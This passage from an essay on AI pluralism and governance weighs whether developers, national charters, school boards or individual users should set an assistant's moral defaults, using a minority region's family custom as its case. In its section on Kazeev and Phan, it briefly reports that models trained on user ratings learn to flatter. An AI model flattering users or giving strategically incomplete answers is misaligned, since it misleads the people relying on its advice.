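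Huang and colleagues reworded the successful statements as instructions and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's own principles. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did equally well in mathematics and language. The researchers had no direct test of whether it followed its principles. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, so a list that included respect for parents and respect for independence would not have settled what the model should tell the eldest daughter.

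Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles from the exercise for its later models, according to Peter and Devlin's *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025). Peter and Devlin count such projects as consultation, because participants have no power over the final model. They propose that developers align models for particular uses and communities, and keep disagreements visible instead of merging them into one list. In the school case, developers would ask people in the region about family advice in schools, where a general principle such as "be respectful" would give little guidance.

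National drafting has begun in Switzerland, where the makers of Apertus, an open model, wrote a charter of 11 articles. Another model used the charter to judge Apertus's answers during training. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the makers tested the charter on 163 Swiss residents, who mostly agreed with it. Romansh is a main language for about 0.5% of Swiss residents, so a random sample of 163 would include, on average, fewer than one such person. The makers plan to invite wider participation in revising the charter. *Living constitutions* (2026) also concerns public participation in aligning national models.

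*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes giving a publicly drafted constitution the force of law. Companies would have to train every leading model used in a country on it, including models for private customers. The drafting would begin with public education and hearings. A smaller group would then write the text in private, and voters or an elected body would ratify it. A special court would hear complaints, and its rulings would guide the training of later models, since repeatedly retraining those already in use would be too expensive. Fines or legal immunity would encourage companies to comply.

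Abiri calls this a thought experiment. It would answer the complaint that no political community has authorised a developer's rules, but that community would be the whole country. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that such collective drafting involves a kind of majority rule. The minority region would therefore need a clause leaving family advice in schools to the regions, much as many federal constitutions leave schooling to states or provinces. A developer might also withdraw its model from a small country instead of retraining it.

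### Setting local defaults

A school board that acts as operator can set a local default in its instructions to the model. When two instructions conflict, the chain of command in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) determines which one the model should follow. A developer can also build a default into a local version of the model through further training.

OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets the limits for such versions. A local version may change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. No local version may help with persecution or mass surveillance.

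Under these limits, the region's board could probably have the assistant ask about the parents' needs before discussing a career, but could not have it misreport what graduates earn. This would give the region most of what it wants with few drawbacks. However, OpenAI runs the programme with national governments, so the region would depend on the ministry to ask on its behalf and on OpenAI to keep the programme going.

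### Refusing a system

Refusal is technically simple, because an institution only has to decline the contract or block the service. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that tribal governments, tenant councils and other local institutions should be able to authorise or reject AI systems within their own domains. They draw on early modern Protestant thinkers who held that a state is made up of smaller communities, each with its own authority. A city or state could also turn down federal money that was conditional on using a particular system.

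Local governments already use this power. Besides New York's ban on generative AI for younger pupils, Mei and Broyde cite Jersey City, which in 2025 banned landlords from using AI to set rents. But their argument relies on American constitutional law and on cases that they acknowledge have nothing to do with AI. A veto also doesn't improve the assistant. If every product on the market gives the same advice, the region can only accept that advice or go without an assistant.

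Mei and Broyde would also let individuals refuse systems that present a dominant morality as neutral. That right should apply equally to a tribe's or region's own assistant, so a community that relied on their argument would have to accept its members' refusals.

### Running a model of one's own

A country can train a model from scratch, as the Swiss did, or adapt one that anyone can download. Either way, it can set norms that no foreign company would accept. South Korea shows why a government might want this. GPT-4's description of the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan contradicted the South Korean government's position and encouraged efforts to build Korean models. A national model could present the government's claim as settled fact, which OpenAI's rules for local versions would not allow. The same freedom would let a government impose its views on its own citizens.

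Control can also be less complete than it looks. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that "AI sovereignty" has become something companies sell. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promotes "sovereign AI" to governments and is working with more than ten countries. Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe, although both are subject to American law. Some of Nvidia's software for building AI models requires a licence that costs at least $4,500 a year for each chip.

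Yew and colleagues compare this with the oil industry in the twentieth century. Foreign companies in the Middle East spoke of partnership and ran training programmes, but mostly taught local workers to operate the companies' equipment. Governments that later nationalised their oil still depended on foreign engineers. Yew and colleagues say the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to buy a resource, whereas AI companies offer to supply one. It still gives a ministry reason to ask who hosts the model, whether its own staff can change it without the supplier's tools, and whether their skills would carry over to another supplier's products.

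A national model can be worth having even if it fails some of these tests, since most countries also import the machines that print their textbooks. But in earlier evaluations, national models often fit local culture no better than foreign ones. The minority region would also still have to persuade the ministry to share control.

### Protection from outsiders or control over members

In *Multicultural Citizenship*, Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of claims that groups make. An external protection shields a group from the wider society's decisions, for example by reserving land that outsiders would otherwise buy. An internal restriction limits what the group's members may do, for example by punishing those who abandon its religion. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal, but reject internal restrictions that stop members from questioning and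 revising their traditions.

For AI settings, it matters who cannot change the default. If the developer needs the board's agreement to change a region's default, but any user can change it freely, the default is an external protection. If users cannot change it either, it is also an internal restriction. A board can therefore prevent the developer from changing the default while leaving members free to do so.

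In practice, protecting a group from outsiders can also restrict its members as a by-product. Kymlicka notes that when an Indigenous people holds its land in common, outsiders cannot buy it, but members also cannot use it as security for a loan. Similarly, a school board that buys the same AI assistant for all its schools limits its pupils' choices, even if it only wants to prevent the ministry from interfering. Such restrictions are easier to justify if they are small and the protection would not work without them.

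A setting that users can change may still restrict them if they cannot find it. OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful", and a switch hidden several menus deep would leave most people with the board's choice. A board could learn how much of its default people want everyone to have by asking what they would choose for themselves and, separately, for everyone. Someone who wants advice based on family duty may not want to impose it on her neighbours. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked 51 Americans both questions about two sets of AI principles.

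### A dissenter, a teenager and a school

An adult in the region may think eldest children owe their parents nothing special. He has little to complain about if the regional library's assistant follows the custom by default and he can switch to other norms in a few seconds, but he has a serious complaint if the board locks the setting or keeps a list of those who change it. In a small town, such a list could discourage people from switching almost as effectively as a lock.

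The girl with the university offer is seventeen, still a minor, and adults may restrict what children see. An age limit on violent or sexual material is defensible because it protects children of every culture. A lock that stopped her from hearing the case for leaving home would put the custom ahead of her interests. Mei and Broyde cite *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) in support of communities that want to shape their own moral life. In that case, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that nobody had asked most of the children for their views, and that some might want to become pianists or astronauts. A seventeen-year-old should be able to ask the assistant for another point of view without it telling her parents, though a nine-year-old has a weaker claim to that privacy.

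A school has to teach something, and the board may decide that lessons will explain the region's custom sympathetically, but it may not make pupils say they agree with it. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), which Mei and Broyde also discuss, the Supreme Court held that a state could not force pupils to salute the flag. By the same reasoning, the assistant could ask pupils to explain why people believe in the eldest child's duty, but it should not mark them down for disagreeing.

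If the board locked the assistant anyway, the ministry should still be slow to intervene. Kymlicka thinks that when a national minority restricts its members, liberals should usually try to persuade it to stop, and should intervene outright only against gross violations of human rights. The girl could instead complain to a court or another independent body.

### Can each user have different norms?

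Some conflicts would disappear if a model followed different norms for different people. Sorensen and colleagues call this "steerable" pluralism. A user could choose a guide, save an instruction or load an add-on trained on a community's texts. One neighbour could then get advice based on family duty while the other got advice based on personal independence, without either group imposing its norms on the other. OpenAI already invests in personalisation and says its work on public input could lead to several defaults that reflect different values.

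Personal settings work well for private advice to adults, as they did for the believer who asks for advice in her own faith. But someone still has to choose the default and the limits on what anyone may change. Personal settings also affect other people, since the girl's parents will live with her decision whichever guide she picks.

The approach fails where many people have to share one answer. Suppose a teacher puts the assistant's answer on a screen in front of 30 pupils, and each pupil independently has a 95% chance of being content with its norms. The chance that the whole class is content is

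$$0.95^{30}\approx 0.21,$$

so about four classes in five would include at least one pupil who objects. The teacher could ask for the range of views that reasonable people hold, which Sorensen and colleagues call "Overton" pluralism. That suits a discussion, though someone has to decide which views count as reasonable.

A judge has to apply one law, and so needs one account of the evidence rather than a range of views. Suppose two brothers dispute who must pay for their mother's care, and the judge's AI assistant summarises the evidence. If it described the elder brother's conduct by the younger one's norms, or each brother's conduct by his own, the summary would be useless or unfair. If people in the region want eldest children to have a legal duty to pay for a parent's care, they should argue for it in a legislature, where opponents can vote against it, rather than write it into the assistant's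 settings.

### Should people's existing values set the norms at all?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should not train AI to reproduce the values people now hold, as many of these arrangements aim to do, because those values often keep societies poor, corrupt or unhappy. People who rate a model's answers also tend to reward agreement over correction, so a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter.

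Kazeev and Phan want a fixed "floor" in place of existing values. A model should try to solve the user's problem competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful, and should refuse if no such way exists. Above the floor, it may adapt its manners to local custom, and it may adapt its advice where values differ and no outside evidence shows one side to be right. They include the choice between individualism and collectivism here, and call career advice "incompetent, not principled" if it assumes a collectivist user is an individualist. They therefore side with the region on the school assistant's family advice.

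They object to cases such as corruption, violence against children and hostility to gay people. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections was common. But people who report a practice may hate it, so this figure is weak evidence of their values. Questions about people's own views provide stronger evidence. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable, and about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

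A defender of group rights can accept much of this and reply that Kazeev and Phan have answered a different question. Self-determination concerns who decides, and debating a rule and voting on it as a people is quite different from clicking on answers as individual users. The school board might even choose a norm that most parents do not yet follow, because the parents want their children to do better. Kazeev and Phan answer a similar objection by noting that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. That is a good reason to limit what a group may decide, but it does not give a developer the right to decide everything else.

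The floor is also less complete than it appears. A model that called homosexuality an illness would fail the accuracy test, but one that expressed moral disapproval need not state anything false. The lawfulness test does not help much either, because Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that rules should apply predictably and to everyone, whatever their content. Excluding such disapproval requires a principle of equal treatment or human rights, which their floor does not include. Their floor handles physical punishment better, because evidence that it harms children makes advice to use it incompetent.

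Someone also has to maintain the floor, and Kazeev and Phan say that public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already do so in practice. They want affected communities to be able to challenge the floor. A group could reasonably ask for seats on the bodies that write those tests, because whoever writes a test of "competent" family advice has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

The floor gives the girl some protection from her own community. Kazeev and Phan count an answer as dishonest if it is "strategically incomplete" to win approval. They also forbid deceiving people for their own good. If she asked what she would gain by leaving, the assistant would have to tell her, whatever the board preferred.
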